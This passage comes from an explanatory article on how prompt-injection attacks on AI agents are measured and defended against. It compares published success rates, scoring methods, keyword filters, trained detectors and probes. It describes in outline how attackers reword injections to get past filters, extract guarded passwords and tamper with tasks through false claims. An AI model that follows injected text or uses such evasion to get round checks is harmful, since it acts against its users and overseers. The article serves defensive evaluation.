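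Even so, the calculated rate is higher than the published 2.68%, and Anthropic doesn't give separate success rates for the two models in this test. It uses the switch to explain the differences between models in September, but doesn't discuss the change since July. It's therefore unclear how much of the 2.68% comes from Opus 5, or whether anything else about the test changed. The evidence doesn't support concluding from the two headline figures that Opus 5 became almost five times as vulnerable in two months.

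### Browsers, code and computer screens

A model that resists injection in one kind of work may not resist it in another. Anthropic's July results are the easiest to compare because they came before the tests included the automatic switch. They include Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic does not offer in its public chat application. The figures are again shares of attempts, measured with thinking on and no injection detectors.

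| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 looked about as safe as Opus 5 in coding, but attacks on it succeeded 66 times as often in the browser test as in coding, and eight times as often as browser attacks on Opus 5. A company that chose Mythos 5 for a browser agent because of its coding result would have made a serious mistake. Newer versions don't always do better, either. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the earlier Mythos Preview succeeded 5.9% of the time in the same browser test in May, a lower rate than for Mythos 5.

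The gap between the two best models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, is much smaller when measured by scenario than by attempt. In the browser, attempts on Opus 5 succeeded four times as often as attempts on Sonnet 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one success was almost the same (11 of 129 for Opus 5 and 9 of 129 for Sonnet 5). The attempt-level gap is larger because attacks on Opus 5 succeeded more often within the scenarios where it was vulnerable.

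The columns don't isolate the effect of the setting, because the attackers differed too. Shade attacked the models in coding and computer use, while the browser attacks came from professional human testers, who had ten attempts per scenario. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison. Reflection ran 11 models in the same agent software, with the same fixed attack template, on tasks from two similar benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The attack succeeded against Muse Glimmer 3.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 17.0% on AgentDyn. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash, it succeeded 17.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 10.0% on AgentDyn. The rates depended on the tasks and the attacker's goals, and neither benchmark had higher rates for every model.

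Model settings can change the success rate just as much. Turning thinking off lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser tests, but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in the coding tests. Advice to turn thinking on or off for security would therefore be wrong for one of these two uses. The labelling error doesn't affect these figures, because it involved only the Claude 5 models.

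The automatic switch to older models also affected Anthropic's September browser test, where attack success rates ranged from 0.28% for Sonnet 5 to 6.04% for Fable 5, with Fable 5.1 at 2.64%. Older models answered 16% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 but accounted for 21 of its 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in about 12% of the attempts that an older model answered and under 1% of the rest.

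### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Two scoring methods can give different results for the same run. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long command-line tasks, such as fixing software or organising files. They planted instructions where the models would read them and collected 26,220 attacked runs without defences. A language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of these runs as successful attacks, averaged over the models, while programmed checks counted 15.4%.

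The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the record of each run and decided whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions. Noticing or quoting the injected text didn't count. The programmed checks looked for specific results, such as a stolen file or changed login credentials. An agent that tried to obey the attacker and failed could therefore count as hijacked according to the judge but safe according to the checks.

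| Model | Judged by a language model | Judged by programmed checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The average gap is about four percentage points because larger disagreements in opposite directions partly cancel out. GPT-5.4 was less vulnerable than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo when scored by the judge, but more than twice as vulnerable when scored by the programmed checks. The difference for GPT-3.5 Turbo may come from its limited ability, since it completed less than a fifth of its ordinary tasks and probably failed many of the attacker's too.

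Nguyen and colleagues also had people label 219 items without seeing the judge's verdicts, then measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The single judge scored 0.53 against the human consensus and tended to miss successful attacks, so the 19.6% may be too low. A committee of three models from different companies scored 0.92 and would be better for future tests, though it costs more to run.

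The 3.2% injection success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from runs that a spending limit cut short. Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading it as robustness, because an agent that stops early has less time to follow an injection.

The software around the model also affected the result. Most of the experiments used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model run one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools. Only 102 of them, or 22.4%, succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second run even in the original program, because models don't behave identically every time, so the change of tools may explain only part of the drop. Even so, a success rate measured in one program is a poor guide to the rate in another.

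Researchers also have to choose which attacks to count. The 8.0% browser rate for Opus 4.5 covers only attacks that the model encountered. Counting injections on pages that the agent never opened would lower the rate, even though the model hadn't resisted them. Anthropic avoided this problem in its later browser tests by choosing scenarios in which the model always encounters the attack.

### Comparing laboratories

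VentureBeat examined the injection results that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by spring 2026 and found that no two were comparable. Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent work. OpenAI gave a single robustness score for connectors, where higher is better. Google claimed increased resistance without giving a number, and Meta had tested its protective software instead of a model. There is no industry standard for any of these measurements.

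GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's connector measure, a failure rate of 3.7%. Opus 5's browser rate in July was also 3.70%, but the match is a coincidence because the two tests used different attacks and different kinds of work. It makes more sense to compare GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, which scored 0.998 on the connector measure. The failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between the two models.

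Testing every company's models with the same attack program would help, but it wouldn't settle which model is safest. Reflection AI commissioned Gray Swan to test its Beam model with the attack program Shade in 85 recorded agent sessions. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but persistent search found a working attack in most scenarios. Reflection AI cautions against comparing the results across models because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude. An attacker tuned to Claude's weaknesses may make other companies' models look safer than they are. A fair comparison would require training a separate attacker against each model, with the same computing power, and publishing the results side by side.

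The size of the bias is hard to estimate. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models, so an attacker trained on Claude isn't necessarily weak against them. Reflection also points out that replaying a recorded session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour, which adds an error that could be in either direction.

### What a usable rate has to state

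A success rate is useful to a reader who can tell how closely the test resembles their own situation. Anyone publishing one should state at least the following:

- **System tested:** the model version, its thinking setting, the agent software and any active defences. If another model answered some of the requests, the report should give its share of the answers and a separate success rate.
- **Attacker:** whether a person or a program wrote the attacks, which models they were developed against, and whether the attacker had practised on the test scenarios or could revise its attacks during the test.
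- **Attempts:** the number of scenarios, the number of attempts at each, and both the attempt-level and scenario-level rates. A curve for several values of *k* is better still, since nobody can calculate it reliably from a single rate.
- **Setting:** what the agent was doing, where the injected text appeared, and whether the count includes attacks that the agent never saw.
- **Scoring:** what counted as success, who or what judged it, and how often the judge agreed with people.
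- **Ordinary performance:** how many of the user's tasks the agent completed without an attack. In Reflection's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the injection only 4.6% of the time on AgentDyn, but it also completed just 21.7% of the tasks when nobody was attacking it.

The September coding result for Opus 5 meets most of these conditions, but only if it is reported with its details. With thinking on and injection detectors off, attacks succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and in 27 of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker had practised on those scenarios against earlier Claude models and had 200 attempts at each scenario. An older model gave 57% of the valid responses.

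## Can a filter on sensitive words protect a model?

A keyword filter can stop some attacks that would otherwise succeed, especially copies of known ones, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can keep rewording the attack. Most of the success rates published for the models of 2026 come from tests without such a filter, so they don't show how much protection a filter would add. The added protection depends on what the filter looks for and how much harmless text its owner can accept blocking.

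### What the filters compare

Developers use keyword filters for three purposes. An *override list* checks incoming text for phrases common in injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. A *topic list* checks incoming text for words related to a sensitive subject. A *secret check* searches the model's reply for a string that should never leave the system, such as a password or access key.

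A filter that looks for override phrases checks only the wording, not who wrote the text or why. It will flag a news article that quotes an injection and miss an injection phrased as an ordinary request.

Lists of sensitive topics come from content moderation. *Filtering* (Schulhoff, 2024), a short guide for developers, gives race, gender discrimination and self-harm as examples of subjects to list, and calls filtering an effective way to keep biased or harmful content out of a model's replies. Filtering may work for offensive content, but an injection can ask for something unrelated to any sensitive subject. The guide also describes the *allowlist*, which blocks everything except approved words. An allowlist could work for a field that takes order numbers, but it would block nearly every email.

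Secrets are the easiest thing to filter for, because the developer knows exactly which string to look for. But the filter misses the same secret in another form, and it doesn't stop an attacker who wants the agent to take an action.

### The case for a word list

Word lists need so little computation that they can be used at scales where other methods can't. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for injected instructions. They judged that trained detectors would need too much computation at that scale, so they used a list of 3,963 phrases instead. Their software searched for all the phrases in a single pass, taking time proportional to the length of the text.

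A word list also gives the same result for the same message every time, and an auditor can trace any blocked message to the entry responsible. When an attack becomes public, a developer can add its wording to the list the same day.

Filtering known phrases is useful because many attackers reuse the same templates. In the web search, 54 templates accounted for 95% of the confirmed injections. That figure overstates how much a word list would catch, since the search itself relied on phrases and couldn't find injections that used none of them. The injections were also weak. When Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models followed the injected text in up to 8% of trials if they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% if the page kept its structure. A filter would therefore have mostly blocked attacks that the models would have ignored.

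In tests, keyword filters have caught widely different shares of attacks. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 handwritten patterns caught only 14.1% of attacks, but 99.2% of the texts they flagged were attacks. A pattern filter in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) caught 68.8% of attacks and flagged 12.9% of harmless text.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested an engine that relied mainly on character patterns and word substitutions. The engine caught 22 of 30 reworded injections and flagged two of 20 harmless documents. It caught all 18 attacks that tried to steal data, misuse tools or change the model's role, but only three of the six that tried to override instructions. The three tests used different attacks and harmless texts, so their results can't be used to rank the filters, but they do show that keyword filters have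 no typical catch rate.

### Gandalf: a word filter guards a password

Gandalf is an online game, run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with a special version of the game. Over five weeks in late 2024, 15,448 players sent it 279,675 prompts.

The game randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application. Players first had to beat a level with no defence and a level where the model had a short instruction to protect the password. They then faced three stronger defences in random order: a word filter, a second call to the language model to check for leaks, and a much longer instruction. The last level combined all three.

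In the version with a general chatbot, the word filter blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", and any reply containing the password itself. To measure how the defenses affected harmless use, the researchers also sent the defended chatbots 1,000 ordinary messages and 60 harmless messages written to resemble attacks. The table gives the range of results for the general chatbot across the three models.

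| Defence | Players who failed | Ordinary messages blocked | Borderline messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20–38% | 0.0–3.2% | 0.0–6.0% |
| Short instruction and word filter | 43–66% | 2.4–8.7% | 23.7–28.0% |
| Short instruction and model as checker | 15–56% | 0.3–6.5% | 1.7–14.0% |
| Long instruction | 82–93% | 0.1–5.6% | 3.5–20.0% |
| All combined | 78–100% | 1.9–11.0% | 26.3–42.0% |

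The share of players who failed was 23 to 31 percentage points higher with the word filter than with the short instruction alone. The filter's true effect was probably larger, because everyone who faced it had already beaten the short instruction. Successful players also needed more prompts, averaging 16 to 22 with the filter and four to seven without it. But 34% to 57% of players got the password despite the filter.

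The selection of players makes the other two applications harder to interpret. When GPT-4o mini summarised text, 81% of players failed against the short instruction but only 55% against the word filter, probably because the weaker players had already dropped out, since the filter is unlikely to have helped attackers. In the third application, a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards, the filter worked like an allowlist, blocking any message without the word "wizard". Between 41% and 48% of players failed against it.

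The long instruction did better than the word filter with every model in the table, but Pfister and colleagues warn against generalising about which type of defence is safest. They had put more work into the long instruction than into the model used as a checker. The checker was also the same model as the chatbot, so one attack could fool both.

The word filter's main drawback was that it blocked harmless text. About a quarter of the borderline messages got no answer, including simple questions about how to protect a password. The borderline set is small and deliberately difficult, so this rate is not an estimate for an ordinary product, though a help desk for forgotten passwords might come close to it.

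Some of the false positives probably came from the choice of passwords, one of which was the word "impeccable". With only the short instruction in place, between 0.8% and 3.8% of replies to harmless messages contained the password as an ordinary word, and a check for the password in replies would have blocked all of them. Pfister and colleagues attribute the extra blocking to the check on incoming messages, but the check on replies probably contributed. Using a long random string as the password would avoid this problem.

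With the long instruction in place, GPT-4's replies to harmless messages were typically about 15% shorter than with no defence, a drawback that a count of blocked messages doesn't show. A word filter doesn't change the replies it lets through.

### The SaTML competition: defenders write their own filters

Lakera's word filter was simple. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, outside teams competed for prizes by building the best defences they could. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

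Each defending team had to protect a random six-character secret given to GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. A team could write an instruction for the model, a short program to filter its replies, and a prompt for a language model that edited the replies. The program received the secret as an input, so it could search for that exact string.

The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences after checking that the defended models could still answer exam questions and hold a normal conversation, which ruled out defences that kept the secret by making the model useless. Attackers then opened 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4.0%) led to the secret, and every defence failed at least once.

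Attackers succeeded in only 4% of chats, but persistent teams succeeded more often. Teams obtained the secret in 610 (51%) of the 1,186 combinations of attacking team and defence. Successful chats also tended to be longer. The attacker sent four or more messages in 15% of them, compared with 6% of unsuccessful chats. A filter that examines each message separately can miss an attack that develops over several.

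These numbers describe complete defences, so they don't isolate the effect of the word filters. All three winning defences used a filter, though, and the organisers were pessimistic about filtering afterwards. They note that it failed even in an unusually favourable case, with a short secret that the defender knew in advance. An attacker could keep trying until something got through, while the defender couldn't keep updating the filter. A filter can even help the attacker, because some teams used its reactions to confirm that they had found the real secret.

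One winning team noticed that six of the seven best defences ran on Llama 2, although GPT-3.5 followed the defenders' instructions better. When an attack on GPT-3.5 succeeded, the model could disguise the secret more thoroughly than Llama 2 could, so a filter was more likely to miss it. If this holds for other models, these filters will become less reliable as models become more capable.

Newer models also need less help keeping a password secret. In 2026, Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini on Gandalf password attacks before giving it their own training in the instruction hierarchy. It resisted 99% of the attacks when the system message set the rule and 98% when the developer's message did. OpenAI's earlier training was therefore enough for the model to resist nearly all the attacks in a fixed test of a task where a word filter was once an important safeguard.

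The 99% can't be compared directly with the 43% to 66% of players who failed in the Gandalf experiment, because those players could adapt their attacks, while the recorded attacks were fixed. The same model did much worse against the paid workers who could revise their attacks, although the workers' tasks were different.

### Harm without a sensitive word

A word filter is unusually well suited to protecting a password, because the harm is a known string appearing in a reply. Agents can do harm without any such string. For the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's current work, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. The words for this action are common in ordinary email, so a topic list that included them would block much of the user's mail.

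A filter for override phrases might still catch an attack with an ordinary goal, but requests in *InjecAgent* often succeeded without such phrases.

Some attacks don't need an instruction either. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026), Amazon researchers Zhang, Bertran and colleagues tested what they call *task tampering*, in which the attacker lets the agent carry on with the user's task but tries to change the result. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The attack succeeds if the agent pays the higher amount, even though the agent did the right task with the right tool.

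The benchmark has 90 such cases from office work, software maintenance and an online marketplace. Each model faced 1,433 attacks. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against DeepSeek V3.1, 20.6% against Claude Sonnet 4, 17.4% against Kimi K2.5, 12.9% against GLM-5 and 11.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average was 17.0%. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026, so attacks may succeed less often against newer ones.

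The study also defines injection more broadly than most. Zhang and colleagues count a text as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer may describe the damage, but the user has said that the order record determines the refund. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reasons, a false reason would be misinformation, not an injection. Many of the attacks are therefore false claims, which other benchmarks would leave out, so the 17.0% isn't comparable with their rates.

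For each case, the researchers wrote several types of attack aimed at the same harmful result. Some stated the outcome the attacker wanted, making them the closest to an ordinary injection. Others misstated a rule, the actions available to the agent or the current facts. The table compares three of these types, with no defence and with a language model that detects and removes suspicious text.

| What the attack targets | No defence | Detection and removal |
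|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The meaning of the data it reads | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The detector worked well against attacks on the goal but much less well against false statements. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a word list, but one would probably miss false statements too, because a false claim about a refund uses the same words as an honest one.

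David C recommends limiting what the system can do instead of relying on blocking malicious text. He quotes a simple rule that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's privileges. Such limits don't depend on how an attack is worded, so an assistant without permission to delete mail can't delete it, however persuasive the request.

Limits of this kind are harder to apply against task tampering. One defence in the study restricted which tools the agent could call and what values it could pass to them. Attacks still succeeded 15.4% of the time because they used tools that the task required. A stricter system, CaMeL, tracked where each value came from and accepted important ones only from trusted sources. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed 13.3% of their tasks when not under attack, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

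### Does a model's failure mean a word list would fail too?

Developers train models to work out what an instruction means and whether to follow it, but some injections still succeed. It is tempting to conclude, without testing a word list, that this cruder defence must fail against those injections too, because it only compares characters.

This doesn't follow, because the two defences can fail on different attacks. An injection might persuade a model and still contain a phrase that has been on every override list since 2022. The question is how many of the attacks that beat the model would also get past the list. If *p* is the attack success rate without the filter, and *c* is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter catches, then

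residual = p × (1 − c)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks would succeed against a model without a filter, so *p* is 5%. A filter that catches 30 of those 50 has a *c* of 60% and leaves 20 successful attacks, a residual success rate of 2%. The residual rate could be anywhere from 5%, if *c* is zero, to 0%, if *c* is 100%, so a developer can't work it out from *p* alone.

Published catch rates don't show *c*, the share of successful attacks that a filter catches, because they usually cover all attacks, including those the model would have resisted anyway. If 50 of 1,000 attacks work, a list could catch 900 attacks but miss all 50, giving it a catch rate of 90% and a *c* of zero. Another list could catch only the 50 that work, giving it a catch rate of 5% and a *c* of 100%. With *p* at 5%, only a catch rate above 95% guarantees that a filter stops any successful attacks. The catch rates of 14.1% and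 68.8% from the filter tests are therefore not values of *c*.

The Gandalf experiment gives some direct evidence that different defences fail on different attacks. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each session, left out those that the short instruction could already stop, and sent the rest to the word filter, the model used as a checker and the long instruction. All three defences blocked the same prompt in only 14.5% of cases. Each blocked some prompts that the other two let through, so the word filter caught attacks that the defences based on interpreting language missed. Blocking every prompt that at least one defence flagged stopped 87% of the attacks, but it also blocked 38% of the harmless borderline messages.

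In the task-tampering results, *c* varies widely for a single defence. Rearranging the formula gives c = 1 − residual/p. For the detector that removed suspicious text, *c* is 84% for attacks on the agent's goal, 35% for false claims about the current facts and 23% for attacks on the meaning of the data. A developer who measured *c* only for attacks on the agent's goal would greatly overestimate the protection against the other two kinds.

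### What happens when attackers can rephrase

The value of *c* depends on the attacks as well as the filter. It may be high against copied attacks, but an attacker who can rephrase will drop any wording the filter blocks and look for wording it doesn't, which lowers *c* even if the filter stays the same.

If each new wording of an effective attack has an independent 60% chance of matching the list, an attacker who tries one wording gets past the filter 40% of the time. The chance that at least one wording gets past rises to 78% with three wordings and 92% with five. Measured per attacker instead of per message, *c* falls from 60% with one wording to 8% with five.

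Real attackers could do better than this, because they can learn from each blocked attempt. They could also do worse, because a wording that avoids the filter's list may be less persuasive to the model. The extra prompts that successful Gandalf players needed are a measure of this difficulty. A filter can therefore be worth having against attackers with little time, even if patient attackers will eventually get past it.

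How quickly *c* falls also depends on what attackers can learn about the filter. An attacker who sends an injection by email may never learn whether a filter blocked it, but someone who can buy the same product can test wordings in private until one works. Publishing the list of filtered words would make it easier to audit but would save attackers this testing.

A filter's alarms can be useful even if an attacker eventually gets past it. David C advises developers to log failed actions, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Pfister and colleagues tested a simple version of this on sessions in which a player had found a prompt that beat every individual defence. Ending the session after three flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of those sessions. That figure is for the combined defence, not the word filter alone, and legitimate users who trigger three alarms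 would also lose their sessions. The method works better against direct injection, where one user sends all the attempts, than against indirect injection, where the attacker can use a new email address or web page each time.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a filter that attackers can't avoid may block too much. As a made-up example, suppose an agent receives a million messages, 100 of which contain an attack. A filter that catches 60% of the attacks and flags 1% of the harmless messages would flag 60 attacks and about 10,000 harmless messages.

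| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All messages | 10,059 | 989,941 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises 60 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 168 is real. Most alarms are false even at a 1% false-positive rate because harmless messages outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one.

Checking each flagged message for one minute would take a person about 168 hours. Without that check, the filter would block nearly 10,000 harmless messages before they reached the model. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that blocking a message this way can be worse than a refusal by the model, because a user can sometimes overcome a refusal by rephrasing or explaining the request.

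The benefit is smaller than the 60 true alarms suggest, since most of those attacks would have failed anyway. If *p* is 5% and the filter catches the same share of successful attacks as of all attacks, it reduces the expected number of successful attacks from five to two. The company blocks about 3,300 harmless messages for each success it prevents. As models become more resistant, the filter prevents fewer successful attacks but still blocks the same amount of harmless text. If *p* is 0.5%, it prevents an average of 0.3 successes per million messages and blocks about 33,000 harmless messages for each success prevented.

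Real false-positive rates can be far above or below 1%. In the Gandalf experiment, adding the word filter blocked an extra 2.4% to 5.5% of ordinary messages, which would be 24,000 to 55,000 in every million. The phrase list that Khodayari and colleagues used on the web matched harmless text far less often. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, it matched 20,350 pages, and the researchers confirmed an injection on 9,676 of them. The other 10,674, about nine in every million pages searched, contained harmless text such as tutorials and news reports.

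More than half of the flagged pages were still false alarms, because real injections were just as rare. But nine false alarms per million would barely burden the company in the example, so a narrow list of override phrases can be practical where a list of common words like "password" is not. The false alarm rate would be higher at a security firm whose staff discuss injections all day. A developer can measure it in advance by running the list on past messages.

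The words that make a keyword list effective also appear in harmless text. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that even trained detectors could flag a harmless sentence because it contained the word "ignore". A secret check for a long random key mostly avoids this problem, because harmless text almost never contains the key.

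## Do trained detectors do better than word lists?

In most of Anthropic's published tests on coding agents, trained detectors stopped roughly 60% to 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but in several tests they made little or no difference. Published catch rates for word lists aren't comparable, because they include attacks that the model would have resisted anyway. Anthropic also reports no results for a word list on the same attacks, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

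### How a detector learns

To build a trained detector, developers collect many texts, label each one as an injection or as harmless, and train a model to predict the labels. For each text *x*, the model produces a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1. If the label *y* is 1 for an injection and 0 for a harmless text, training typically reduces the loss

−y log s(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − s(x))

When the text is an injection, only the first term counts. A score of 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

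A trained detector can flag wording that nobody anticipated, provided the wording resembles the injections in its training examples, whereas a word list can match only the terms someone thought to include. For example, a detector might flag several paraphrases of the garden centre's request to star its newsletter, although "star" and "important" would be useless entries on a word list.

A trained detector can also end up behaving much like a word list. If "ignore" appears mostly in the injections among its training examples, the detector may learn to react to the word itself. *InjecGuard* measured this with 339 harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60%, which means they wrongly flagged around two in five texts. The researchers made the set difficult on purpose, so ordinary mail should cause far fewer false alarms.

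### Choosing the threshold

The developer picks a threshold, and the detector blocks any text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. The hypothetical figures below are for an agent that receives a million messages, 100 of them attacks.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
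| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 30 more attacks and blocks 2,900 more harmless messages, or about 97 for each extra attack. Lowering it again to 0.3 blocks about 1,130 more harmless messages for each extra attack caught. If the model itself would have resisted 95% of those attacks, the number of harmless messages blocked per successful attack prevented is 20 times higher, at roughly 1,900 for the first step and 23,000 for the second. A company whose agent can make payments might accept blocking 1,900 harmless messages to prevent one successful attack, but few would accept blocking 23,000. The owner of a word list can adjust this tradeoff only by adding or removing words, which is much clumsier.

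Anthropic describes this trade-off for a different set of classifiers, which stop people from using its models for dangerous work such as hacking. These classifiers have a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, which blocked more requests from people doing nothing wrong. It says the classifiers on Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

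Anthropic's tables from July and September 2026 give attack success rates with its injection detectors but no false-positive rates. This is a serious gap, because a detector that flagged everything would also reduce the success rate to zero. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti and colleagues tested a detector that lowered attack success to 8% but raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer of its ordinary tasks.

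### Text coming in and actions going out

Developers can put a detector in several places. A *separate classifier* is usually a small model that checks a message before the main model processes it. It takes little compute and works with any main model, but it has little information about the task, so it may not be able to determine whether the user wanted the agent to follow an instruction in an email.

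In AI research, a *probe* is usually a small classifier that reads another model's internal state. Anthropic describes the function of its injection probes as checking tool output for signs of an injection before the model uses that output.

An *action classifier* examines the tool call that an agent is about to make and blocks it if it looks dangerous. In the inbox example, it would need to detect that starring a message isn't part of summarising one, but it wouldn't need to recognise anything in the newsletter. The method misses harm that lies in the agent's words, such as a false figure in a summary, because there is no dangerous call to block.

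Anthropic combines probes with an action classifier in what it calls *auto mode*, now the default permission setting in its coding tool, Claude Code.

### Results for coding agents

Anthropic tested its coding agents with the probes off and on, using Gray Swan's attack program Shade. The results are more useful than an ordinary catch rate because we can use them to directly estimate *c*, the share of otherwise successful attacks that a defence stops. The table gives the September results for some of the models, with *c* in the fifth column.

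| Model | Shade version | Probes off | Probes on | Successes removed | Scenarios broken, off and on (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, thinking | older | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% | 31, 18 |
| Opus 5, thinking | older | 2.68% | 0.39% | 85% | 27, 11 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | older | 0.3% | 0.09% | 70% | 7, 5 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | older | 0.15% | 0.20% | none | 4, 7 |
| Fable 5.1, thinking | stronger | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% | 38, 36 |
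| Fable 5, thinking | stronger | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% | 40, 39 |
| Opus 5, thinking | stronger | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% | 40, 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | stronger | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% | 36, 35 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | stronger | 40.30% | 37.51% | 7% | 40, 40 |

The rise for Sonnet 5 without thinking, from 0.15% to 0.20%, is almost certainly noise. It is a change from about 12 successes in 8,000 attempts to about 16, and a probe that flags suspicious text has no obvious way to help an attacker. The changes for Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's July test are also almost certainly noise. Its rate fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. When a model already resists nearly every attack, a test of this size can't show whether the probes help.

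For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the probes blocked about the same share of successful attacks from the stronger attacker as from the older one. That is encouraging, since the stronger attacker was much better at beating the models. But Anthropic says Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker against earlier Claude models and doesn't say whether the probes were running during the training. If they weren't, the attacker was trained to get past the models but not the probes.

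The last column shows that, against the stronger attacker, the probes on Opus 5 cut successful attempts by four fifths but did not reduce the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. At an 18.21% success rate, 200 attempts produce an average of 36 successes per scenario, and an attacker needs only one. The probes would therefore help a good deal against someone who sends one email, but very little against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed.

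Sonnet 5 was by far the most resistant model without probes, but with them, injections succeeded less often against Fable 5.1. The injections that fool Sonnet 5 may be hard for any system to recognise, so the probes miss them too, or the probes may work less well with that model. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it means a developer can't use a model's injection success rate without probes to predict its rate with them.

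Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the first row, so the 78% mostly measures how well the probes protected that older model. The 78% is consistent with the July results, in which Opus 4.8 was tested under its own name and the probes cut its rate by 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%. Opus 5, which had no automatic switch to another model in July, went from 0.56% to 0.18%.

The switch also shows that safeguards can work against each other, since another classifier brought in a weaker model and the probes have to make up for it. Anthropic says it is working on these interactions.

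### Results for screens and browsers

The probes helped much less with agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. In September, they did not change the attack success rates for Fable 5.1 (0.07%) or Opus 5 with thinking (0.18%), but with only two and five successes in 2,800 attempts, those rates had little room to fall. Opus 5 without thinking is a better test because more attacks succeeded against it, and its rate fell only from 3.57% to 3.29%. Fable 5's rate fell from 2.50% to 1.93%. The rate for Sonnet 5 without thinking fell much further, from 4.86% to 1.04%.

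Older models show the same weakness. In July, probes cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 with thinking by 28%, compared with 70% in coding. VentureBeat reports that safeguards on Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the chance of a success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. If that test used the same 14 scenarios as the later ones, the safeguards prevented any success in three more of them. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but these agents often receive injected text as part of an image, which may make it harder for a probe to recognise.

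The browser results are far better, and they are the only ones here that include an action classifier. In July, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in about 406 of 1,290 attempts (31.5%) with no safeguards and in one (0.08%) with auto mode on. The success rate fell from 29.7% to zero against Mythos 5 and from 3.70% to zero against Opus 5.

In September, auto mode stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in 110 new scenarios. One attack succeeded against Fable 5 after an automatic switch to Opus 4.8. Anthropic rated that scenario low severity.

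With auto mode on, the large July difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 disappeared. Mythos 5 would still be less safe against a new kind of attack that both detectors missed, because it followed almost a third of the attacks it encountered, while Opus 5 would have a good chance of ignoring the new attack.

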